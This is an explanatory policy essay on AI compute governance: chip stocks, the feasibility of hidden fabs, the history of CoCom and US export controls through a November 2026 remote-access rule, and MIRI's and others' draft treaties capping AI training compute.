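Forty million installed H100-equivalents, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% of it for a year, would do

4 × 10^7 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 5 × 10^29 FLOP

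The largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated by mid-2026 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The existing stock of chips could do 1,000 such runs in a year. In practice most chips are used to run models for users, but a tenth of the stock could still do 100 runs a year. The same number would be possible if nine tenths of the chips had failed and the rest were used only for training.

Even China's known sites are big enough for such runs. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). In theory, it could complete two a year if Huawei's software could support them.

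A halt in production would do more to limit the size of the largest run. Horinger has 7% of the compute of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so Colossus 2 must have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In a year, Colossus 2 could carry out a run about 30 times as large as the biggest one above, and a tenth of the world's stock could carry out a run 100 times as large, if engineers could link that many sites. How much a halt would delay AGI therefore depends on how much more compute AGI needs. The existing chips are enough if it needs 30 times as much as today's largest runs. If it needs 10,000 times as much, the entire stock would take ten years, and many of the chips would fail in that time.

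### Gaming cards and other consumer hardware

Graphics cards for video games do the same kind of arithmetic as AI accelerators, because Nvidia developed its accelerators from them. Epoch AI leaves gaming cards out of its counts, so any total has to start from assumptions. If people own 100 million reasonably modern cards, each a twentieth as fast as an H100, together they would equal 5 million H100s, or an eighth of the installed AI stock. In theory, they could support 125 of the large training runs a year.

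Gaming cards in people's homes could not be used together to train a large model, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results. In Nvidia's current systems, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to others in its rack and 100 gigabytes a second beyond it. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second is 40,000 times slower than the connection beyond the rack. Memory is also an obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, and many gaming cards have 8 to 16 gigabytes. Training methods that exchange data less often would help more with slow connections than with limited memory.

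A company could instead fill a data centre with gaming cards. The fastest have perhaps a fifth of an H100's speed, so it would need about 200,000 of them to complete one of the large runs in a year. At 450 watts each, they would draw 90 megawatts before cooling, about as much as a small city, and the purchase would be hard to miss. Getting around a cap this way would be expensive, but a large company could afford it.

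Professional graphics cards also make it harder to distinguish AI chips from other chips. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a card for workstations and servers, has about the same speed and memory bandwidth as the cheaper version of Huawei's Ascend 950, China's newest accelerator. A cap that covered only chips sold for AI would miss cards like this.

### Could anyone hide a fab?

Gwern doubts that fabs could be hidden, partly because they take so much construction. For one fab in Arizona, Intel planned to dig out 875,000 cubic yards of earth and put up 21,000 tons of structural steel, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*. The crane for the roof arrived in about 250 truckloads, and Intel expected the project to take 10.5 million hours of work. Another Intel fab has 400,000 square feet of clean rooms. These examples are old, and leading fabs have grown since.

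Satellites can detect construction on that scale. Epoch AI estimates the power supply of data centres such as Horinger partly from satellite images of their cooling equipment, and a fab also has large cooling and water plants. Satellites can't show what a building makes, so a government might pass off an AI chip fab as one for car parts, but it would have more trouble disguising its purchases. A leading fab needs EUV machines, and ASML knows where it has delivered each one and sends engineers to maintain them. A fab without EUV could use older machines, which many more companies own, but it would still need a steady supply of chemicals, spare parts and experienced staff. A large secret fab therefore seems very unlikely, except perhaps in a country that makes all its own equipment, and no country does today.

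A small secret fab is easier to imagine. If it processed 1,000 wafers a month, a twentieth of a normal production unit, and got 45 working H100-class dies from each, it would make 540,000 dies a year. That is a little over 1% of today's stock, but enough for about 13 of the large training runs a year. Few secret fabs could approach that yield, since TSMC needed decades and huge volumes to reach it.

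Secret production inside a known fab would be harder to detect. A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month could make a million H100-class dies a year with less than a tenth of its capacity and use the rest for phone chips, so from outside it would look like any other busy fab. Inspectors would have to check what the lines were making or track memory shipments, since a million H100s need about five million stacks of HBM and only a few companies can supply them.

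## What have chip export controls slowed?

The longest attempt to keep general-purpose computers from a rival began in 1949, when the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. For 45 years, its members agreed on lists of goods that their companies could not freely sell to the Soviet bloc. Since October 2022, the United States has used narrower controls to try to keep AI chips from China.

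### What the Soviet bloc could not buy

CoCom was an informal body with no founding treaty. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* reports that CoCom's early lists even included typewriters. CoCom began controlling computers in 1958, and over the years it narrowed its lists to high technology.

Whether a computer could be exported often depended on its speed. By the 1970s, European companies wanted to sell computers to the Eastern bloc. The Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War* describes how the United States kept Britain in CoCom, the Western export-control committee, by letting it export its slower machines while strictly controlling faster ones. Washington also refused some sales by American companies. Time reported that it blocked the sale of one $13 million computer because such machines help develop modern weapons.

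Enforcement was weak. Of the 17 members, only the United States controlled what happened to goods after the first sale, and governments mostly overlooked evasion. In the early 1980s, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the KGB restricted controls for machine tools, which helped make Soviet submarines quieter. Norway's trade ministry had listed the equipment as spare parts for a civilian plant. The sale was the only case of evasion Galeev and Sastry found that provoked a strong American response.

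### How far Soviet computing fell behind

The Soviet Union was close behind the leaders in early computing. Its first computer that stored its program in memory, as modern computers do, ran in 1951, two years after Britain's and one year after the first American ones. By the mid-1960s the American lead was overwhelming, according to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979). IBM built more than 14,000 computers of a single series between 1960 and 1963. The Soviet Union made perhaps 3,000 of its most important model, including the transistor version, over about 15 years.

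The CIA, in *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), measured the lag by the dates on which each country first delivered equivalent civilian products.

| Technology | American lead in 1985 |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years |
| Magnetic disks | about 10 years |

The CIA thought the lead would be at least several years longer if it counted volume and quality. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. It noted that low volume was also a handicap, because American manufacturers found production faults by making chips in huge numbers.

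### How much of the lag came from the controls

The CIA's summary of the lag listed only domestic causes. Factories put production quotas ahead of quality, and managers gained little from taking risks on new technology. Secrecy kept institutes from learning about each other's work, so they duplicated it. Officials also feared that widespread computers would loosen their control of information.

Goodman also put much of the blame on Soviet choices. He argued that the Soviet military could have had better transistor computers before 1964 if it had pressed for them. Soviet travel restrictions kept engineers from learning abroad, and customer service was so poor that replacing a faulty part could take a year. One institute in Uzbekistan kept its computer in a room without air conditioning and ran it for three hours a day, when the norm was fifteen.

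The Soviet Union could buy a complete factory and still get little from it. A Japanese company sold it a plant in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, which holds up well under radiation, and handed the plant over in December 1976 with full documentation. The company stopped making plated-wire memory itself that same year. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5% of its capacity for that period. According to the CIA's report, the shortfall was due to poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

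Other evidence suggests that the controls mattered. The CIA expected that more complete factories, or detailed production know-how, would narrow particular gaps at least for a while, so denying them must have slowed the Soviet Union to some extent. Tech Monitor reported that CoCom limits hampered Soviet purchases late in the Cold War, although a shortage of foreign currency did too.

Cappiello (2010) argues in the history thesis *Minding the Gap* that Western controls and Soviet policy together widened the gap between Soviet and Western computing, partly through a loosening of the controls. In 1967 the United States relaxed its rules and let Eastern Europe license production lines for low-performance computers. Within months the Soviet government shifted money from its own computer research to acquiring and copying Western designs. From then on, Soviet engineers mostly followed Western designs,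 so their machines came out later than the originals.

None of these authors estimates how much of the lag the controls caused. Western Europe offers a rough comparison, because its companies had also fallen far behind American ones by the mid-1960s, without any embargo. But Europeans could buy American computers, which Soviet users often could not. The controls therefore probably did more to limit which computers the Soviet bloc could use than to cause its industry's weakness. Galeev and Sastry judge that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", but they also call its results mixed.

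A National Academies panel concluded in 1991 that low prices, high volumes and a growing number of producers had made controls on computers less feasible. A law restricting ordinary computers today would face the same problem on a far larger scale. AI accelerators are easier to control because so few companies can make them.

### What the American controls measure

The current controls score a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. Many chips can do twice as many operations a second on numbers half as long, so their TPP is the same at either length.

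In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to send China chips that scored at least 4,800 on its measure of computing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. It also restricted equipment for Chinese fabs that make advanced processors or memory. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's speed at the arithmetic used in AI but had slower links to other chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

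The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised these rules a year later. It dropped the test of link speed, so the H800 needed a licence too, and added a test of performance per unit of chip area. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the changes were meant to close loopholes in both buying and making high-end chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. It was poor for training models but good for running finished ones, because running them depends heavily on memory speed.

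### Tightening and easing since 2024

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on more chipmaking tools and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that the ban covers any customer in China and any customer elsewhere whose owner is headquartered in China. Sellers may apply for a licence, but the government's default is to refuse. The rule affected Huawei, which bought its HBM from the same three companies as everyone else.

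The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have extended export licensing to most of the world. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce the framework, and allowed H20 sales again that summer.

The United States then eased its controls twice more. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended a rule that had extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies. The suspension was to run until 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended it. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that it would refuse to license exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. The bureau now considers these applications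 case by case, provided the chips are already on sale in the United States.

The January change was large. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. It scores more than three times the 2022 threshold and is about twice as fast as Huawei's newest accelerator. Under a licence, a Chinese company could buy a better chip than any available at home.

### The rule of November 2026

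The controls had a wide gap, because they covered shipping chips to Chinese companies but not renting chips to them. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters in May that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence, just as its parent does. But if a Malaysian company owned the chips, a developer in Beijing could train a model on them over the internet.

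On 16 November, the bureau filed a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the sender knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain companies. It covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will consider applications case by case.

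"Significant" means a total above 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis. That is about 750 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s could do about 10^25 FLOP in a year. They would need about 50 years to complete a training run as large as the biggest that Epoch AI had estimated by mid-2026. A developer could instead rent chips in 50 data centres, but the rule adds together the chips in sites that are networked to work as one. The rule would therefore do more to stop a large training run than to stop a developer from running small experiments or answering users across many separate sites.

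A data centre that already served such companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt, on the grounds that they are less of a threat to national security. This exemption will be hard to police, because a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, and the two uses look much the same from outside the data centre.

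The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced processors made at foreign foundries. Galeev and Sastry note that TSMC may already have made millions of restricted AI chips for Huawei. The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's worldwide licensing plan.

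According to the bureau's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which suggests how divided the government was. President Trump said one camp wants to be friendly with China and the other wants "a blowup", and called both views acceptable, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule is only weeks old, so the evidence on what controls achieve comes from earlier versions.

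### How much computing power reached China

By the end of 2025, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, while the United States had about 14 million, or 72%. OpenAI and Anthropic together were then using 2.4 to 3.2 million, more than all of China had.

These figures leave out smuggled chips. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. China's stock at the end of that year was probably around 700,000 H100-equivalents, if its share was the same then as now. Smuggled chips would increase that stock by up to a fifth at the median estimate, and could increase it by half at the high end.

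Chinese companies may have obtained more computing power by renting it. They have used data centres in Thailand and Malaysia to train AI models. Reuters reported, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Commerce Department delayed its replacement for the Biden plan. An H100 cost $26,000 in 2025, so each billion dollars would buy about 38,000 of them, excluding the cost of servers and buildings.

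Renting chips and smuggling them can be hard to tell apart, as with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly sent on to China. That sum would have bought about 460,000 H100s, equal to nearly a quarter of China's known stock. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls.

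### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In a technical report in late 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading American models because it was trained with less compute. Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research, while his own team needed most of its compute to serve customers. He gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

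These statements are good evidence of a shortage, since companies that want investors and customers have little reason to advertise their weaknesses. They are weaker evidence that export controls caused it, because American AI companies also complain that they lack chips, and the controls don't restrict their purchases. Liang blamed the bans directly, but the other two statements could also have come from companies that had less money to spend.

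### The lag between Chinese and American models

Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that every model to lead its Capabilities Index since 2023 had been American. Chinese models reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. One of the quickest responses was DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI first previewed such a model.

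Chinese models were behind before the controls existed. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and Huawei and its partners announced PanGu-α, a Chinese model of similar size, eleven months later. They had trained it on much less text, so the real lag was probably longer. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore gives no sign that the controls widened the gap, but it cannot rule out that Chinese companies would have caught up completely without them.

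### Could the controls account for the lag?

Attributing any of the lag to the controls requires an estimate of how much compute Chinese companies would have had without them. In November 2023, Nvidia said that China and the other affected countries had recently brought in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China would otherwise have kept a share of that size, the controls have roughly halved its compute. That share is an imperfect guide, because Chinese companies were buying early for fear of further bans, and American companies have increased their spending enormously since.

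The next step is to turn missing compute into time. Training compute at the leading companies grows about 5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency perhaps 3.5-fold, so effective compute grows about 17.5-fold. A developer with R times less compute than the leader, but equally good methods, then trails by

lag in years = ln(R) / ln(17.5)

Having half the compute means a lag of about three months. Having one seventh, roughly China's total compared with America's, means a lag of about eight months. That is close to the observed seven months, but the match may be partly luck, because national totals are a poor guide to how much compute any one company puts into its largest training run.

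On these numbers, the controls would explain roughly three months of the lag, and America's greater spending would explain most of the rest. The effect of the controls would be larger if, without them, China could have bought the tools and memory to make many more chips of its own, and smaller if smuggled and rented chips made up for much of the loss.

Differences in methods and experience also affect the lag, which makes the effect of the controls harder to estimate. Chinese developers can shorten the lag without extra chips by reading published research and training their models on the output of American ones. They may also have less experience with very large training runs, which would lengthen it. To separate these effects from those of the controls, a researcher would need to know the compute, methods and training data behind comparable models on both sides, and companies publish little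 of this.

Chips bought before a ban keep working for years, and Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM lasted into 2026. A short lag in 2024 or 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the controls have failed. They should matter most in the period now beginning, but the January easing has made their effect harder to judge. Supporters can attribute a shrinking lag to the H200 licences and a growing one to the limits on memory.

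### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Nvidia has long argued for selling chips to China. The usual argument is that a ban gives Huawei a captive market. Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia must buy at home, and their money pays for better Chinese chips and software. The Soviet decision of 1967 lends this some support, since the government cut back its own research after being offered Western designs. Galeev and Sastry add that China is better placed than the Soviet Union was to build an industry under pressure. It can sell its products abroad, has hired specialists from ASML and TSMC, and can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals.

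China had already decided to build its own chip industry before the controls. It set up a national chipmaking fund in 2014, and in 2015 its Made in China 2025 plan set targets for self-sufficiency. Huawei announced its first Ascend accelerators in 2018, four years before the controls on AI chips. The government would probably have kept pursuing self-sufficiency even if Nvidia had kept selling its AI chips there.

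Both arguments concern demand, but Huawei is currently limited by supply, mainly of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). More customers would not enable it to make more chips now, although the promise of future sales may attract investment. The controls on memory and chipmaking tools restrict supply directly. In testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) called the controls on chipmaking equipment the foundation of all the others, because a ban on selling chips to China matters only while China cannot make them itself.

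Export controls probably slow Chinese chipmaking for now, mostly because of the bans on chipmaking tools and memory. A ban on finished chips alone would be more likely to help Huawei, since it would remove foreign competition without cutting off Huawei's supplies. The overall effect could reverse in the 2030s if the pressure leads China to master EUV lithography sooner than it otherwise would have.

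### Who gets the chips instead

Chip export controls mostly move compute between countries, so they do little to delay AGI. Accelerators are scarce, and a chip that Nvidia is barred from selling to a Chinese company can usually go to an American one. If American companies are the closest to AGI, denying chips to China could even bring it about slightly sooner. CoCom's restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc did not slow the leading country either, and American computers improved throughout the Cold War.

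A longer lead could let an American company or government slow down without being overtaken. But the controls don't require anyone to use the lead that way, and the bureau justifies them by citing rival countries' military and intelligence uses of AI, not the danger of AGI itself.

Chip export controls are more useful as a test of enforcement. Regulators took about a year to close the loophole for chips with slow chip-to-chip links, 26 months to restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 49 months to cover rented compute. The length of task that AI systems can complete has recently been doubling in less than four months, so a rule meant to delay AGI would need to close such gaps faster.

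Enforcement has worked best on large machines with a single seller. There is no public sign that anyone has smuggled a 165-ton EUV machine into China. AI chips, by contrast, fit in a suitcase, and customers can rent them without moving them. Grunewald and another researcher, Michael Aird, have proposed a registry of AI chips because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not know where the chips are once they leave the country.

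## How would a worldwide cap on AI computing work?

Export controls leave the leading country free to buy as many chips as it can afford, whereas a worldwide cap would limit the leaders too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed proposal. It contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with notes on each. The treaty is meant to stop AI progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, and to maintain the halt for decades if necessary. As in dath ilan, the halt would last until researchers had learned to make superintelligence safe, but the reason for it would be public.

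### The coalition

The United States and China would lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, someone in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The two governments would form an Executive Council in which each has a veto. A technical body under the council would keep registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan makes most AI chips, but its disputed status makes it hard to sign treaties. It could accept inspections through a side arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

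The vetoes may be necessary to get both governments to join, but they could also protect a government that breaks the agreement. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of both council members, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, had a council of fifteen countries and let a majority order an inspection. In the later version, each government would rely more on its own intelligence services and could act on what they found without the other's permission.

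### Limits on training

The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using models trained before the treaty, whatever their size, but could not give them more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

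A run of 10^24 FLOP cost about a million dollars in 2025. DeepSeek's V3 took three times as much compute, and the largest run that Epoch AI had estimated by mid-2026 took about 500 times as much. The model by Whitfill and colleagues gives a rough idea of what that gap means. If task length rises with compute to the power 0.45, a run 500 times smaller produces a system that can complete tasks about one sixteenth as long:

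500^0.45 ≈ 16

A new model at the limit would then manage tasks that take a person two or three hours, while the best existing systems can manage tasks that take a working week. Since companies could keep running those systems, the cap would hold AI at roughly the level it had reached when the treaty took effect.

The cap would limit compute because compute can be estimated before training starts. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that a limit on ability would be more direct, but a system's abilities can't be measured until it has been trained, which may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs, and the drafters admit they are gambling that 10^24 FLOP is too little with the methods that exist when the treaty begins. Because of this uncertainty, they set the limit well below the largest current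 training runs.

### Registering the chips

Anyone with a cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a registered and monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. To find undeclared clusters, governments would combine sales records, satellite images, electricity data, interviews and tips from insiders, who could claim asylum in member countries.

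Inspectors would check that the chips at registered sites were running existing models and not training new ones. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a model does, so slow connections between chips would make large training runs impractical. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

The distinction between running and training models made more sense in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues drew it. They thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. Since then, Jaffe and Sherburn have found that Claude Opus 5.5 chooses AI experiments more efficiently than human experts. An inspector who looked only for training runs would miss a permitted model that was doing forbidden research. Catching it would require monitoring what people ask their models to do, an invasive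 control that Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

### New chips and new methods

Fabs could keep making AI chips under the treaty. Inspectors would track each chip, including its high-bandwidth memory, from production to a registered site, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also limit yearly production to what was needed to replace old chips and allow modest growth, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

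Scher and colleagues considered stricter versions of the cap. A ban on all new AI chips would make smuggling less of a problem, but the world would lose the benefits of using those chips safely. Destroying existing chips and closing the supply chain might give other countries a decade or more of warning, because a country that cheated would first have to rebuild the chip industry. They decided that governments could track chips well enough to make this unnecessary.

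The treaty goes furthest beyond a cap in its limits on research. It would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, better AI chip designs, and advances in chip manufacturing. Unless the technical body defined the manufacturing restriction narrowly, phones and laptops would stop improving too, because their chips are made with the same processes as AI chips.

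The treaty combines all four hardware policies. Its core is a compute cap. The restriction on chip research is a chip-progress freeze, the optional limit on output is a production cap, and the ban on sales to countries outside the treaty is an export control.

To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and pay some of them to do something else. Western governments did something similar for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers by the drafters' estimate, and perhaps only a few hundred of them are critical. Restricting ideas also has a precedent. Under a 1946 American law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Courts haven't settled whether this violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped the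 1979 case that might have decided it.

But AI researchers can test many ideas on a few chips, whereas nuclear physicists need uranium to turn an idea into a bomb. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a project on a new kind of AI might involve only a few people and ordinary computers. People are therefore likely to evade the research ban more often than the rest of the treaty.

### Countries that stay outside

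Members would sell no AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. They could buy chips themselves, use the coalition's computers for approved purposes and get help paying for monitoring. Countries that refused to join could face import bans on their AI services, and then sanctions. If there were credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, any member could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

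MIRI argues that the treaty could work without every country. If the United States, China and their allies joined, no one else could make advanced chips, and the chips already outside the coalition would gradually wear out. Chipmaking is concentrated in a few countries, which supports this argument. Software is the harder problem, because researchers in a country with few chips could keep looking for methods that need less compute. MIRI thinks they would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

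MIRI gives North Korea as one example of how to treat a country that defies such a treaty. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and suffered severe sanctions, but it still built nuclear weapons. Threats would be even less credible against the two founding members, the United States and China, since bombing a data centre in either country could start a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues mention that each country could instead install switches that let the other permanently disable its chips, but they left this out of the draft.

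### Is sixteen chips too low a limit?

One reader of the proposal objected that the limit on unregistered clusters was needlessly strict. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 2,000 years to repeat a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (16 × 0.5 × 10^15) ≈ 6.25 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 2,000 years

Runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, so the reader saw no reason to forbid clusters that would need more than a lifetime to complete one. Even if methods became ten times as efficient, such a run would still take about 50 years on 64 chips.

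The drafters replied that they chose 16 chips to enforce the limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times smaller than the run in this calculation. They added that companies now do much of their training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. At that speed, 16 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is too slow to be practical, and 64 chips would take six months.

The next table uses the drafters' assumptions of 8-bit numbers and half of top speed. The times for the largest run come from the same arithmetic, and the last column gives the drafters' view of how hard each cluster would be to find.

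| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Can governments find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 2 months | Easily |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 19 months | Probably |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 16 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 160 years | With difficulty |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 1,000 years | With difficulty |

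A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the treaty in 12 days, and governments might not find it. But it would need 16 years to repeat the largest training run. With today's methods, the clusters most likely to escape notice are therefore too slow to catch up with the best existing systems.

### Why the limit would have to fall

The objection weakens if methods keep improving. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *a* each year. To keep legal training runs from producing better systems, the limit after *t* years would have to be

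L(t) = 10^24 / a^t

Scher and colleagues use the estimate that *a* is about 3. The limit would then have to fall to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, and 16 chips can do that much computation in a week. The limit on unregistered clusters would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. An H100 is only three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, so the rule would cover home computers a year or two later. The drafters doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

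If governments left the limit at 10^24 instead, legal runs would match the largest run in the table after

ln(500) / ln(3) ≈ 5.7 years

At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it would take 2.7 years. A compute cap without a research ban would therefore delay AI by a few years and then stop working. This is the drafters' main reason for restricting research.

Whether the limit is 16 or 64 chips matters less than whether the research ban holds. A 64-chip limit would be safe for a long time if the ban held, but even a 16-chip limit would not be safe for long if the ban failed completely. At threefold annual progress, quadrupling the limit is equivalent to only about 15 months of progress. The limit also has a practical minimum, since MIRI admits that governments probably cannot reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s even now.

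Delay in starting the treaty also weakens the cap, because algorithms keep improving in the meantime. The drafters chose the limit of 10^24 FLOP in 2025, assuming the treaty would take effect in one to two years. A year has since passed without negotiations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run of that size can now achieve what took 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2025.

### Two other designs

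Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who work on AI policy, drafted a shorter treaty in 2023 with the same limit of 10^24 FLOP. It would ban owning and using models above the limit as well as training them. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that were already above it in mid-2025, so people would have to give up most of the leading AI systems. The MIRI treaty doesn't require this because nobody can recall models that companies have released for anyone to download. Miotti and Wasil's draft would also ban AGI by name, but it wouldn't ban research into better methods. Instead, members would meet at least once a year to revise the limits. Countries would report their own chips, and later negotiations would set up an agency to check the reports.

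In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes building the limits into the chips. He would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's cap. He would also limit an AI system's running speed to 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s at top speed. To keep running, each chip would need regular permission from an outside controller, at first probably the company that sold it. Chips could also be designed to connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters.

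Aguirre would also count compute more strictly, by including in a model's total the compute used to train any other model it learned from. A company therefore could not get under the cap by distilling a huge model into a small one.

| | Miotti and Wasil | Aguirre | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training banned above | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Oversight begins at | 10^21 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
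| Existing models above the limit | Banned | None when proposed | Allowed |
| Limit on running speed | None | 10^20 FLOP per second | None fixed |
| Ban on research into better methods | No | No | Yes |

Aguirre believes that the relevant chips already have the security features needed for a first version of his plan. Scher and colleagues think a determined government could get around those features, and they cite an estimate that secure features would take two to five years to develop, so they rely on inspectors for now. If they are right, Aguirre's plan could restrain companies much sooner than it could restrain China.

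Aguirre's cap would also do less to delay AGI. The largest known training run by mid-2026 had used half the computing the cap would allow, and training compute grows about fivefold a year, so the cap would only now be starting to limit developers. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent a powerful AGI unless the limit is quite low. He intends the cap to stop superintelligence, and would discourage AGI by making developers liable for any harm it caused and by requiring licences for the most capable systems. He also expects that the cap would have to be lowered as methods improved.

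### What the law says in December 2026

No country caps AI computing. Several laws set compute thresholds, but a company may exceed them if it takes on extra duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A 2025 California law uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in 2025.

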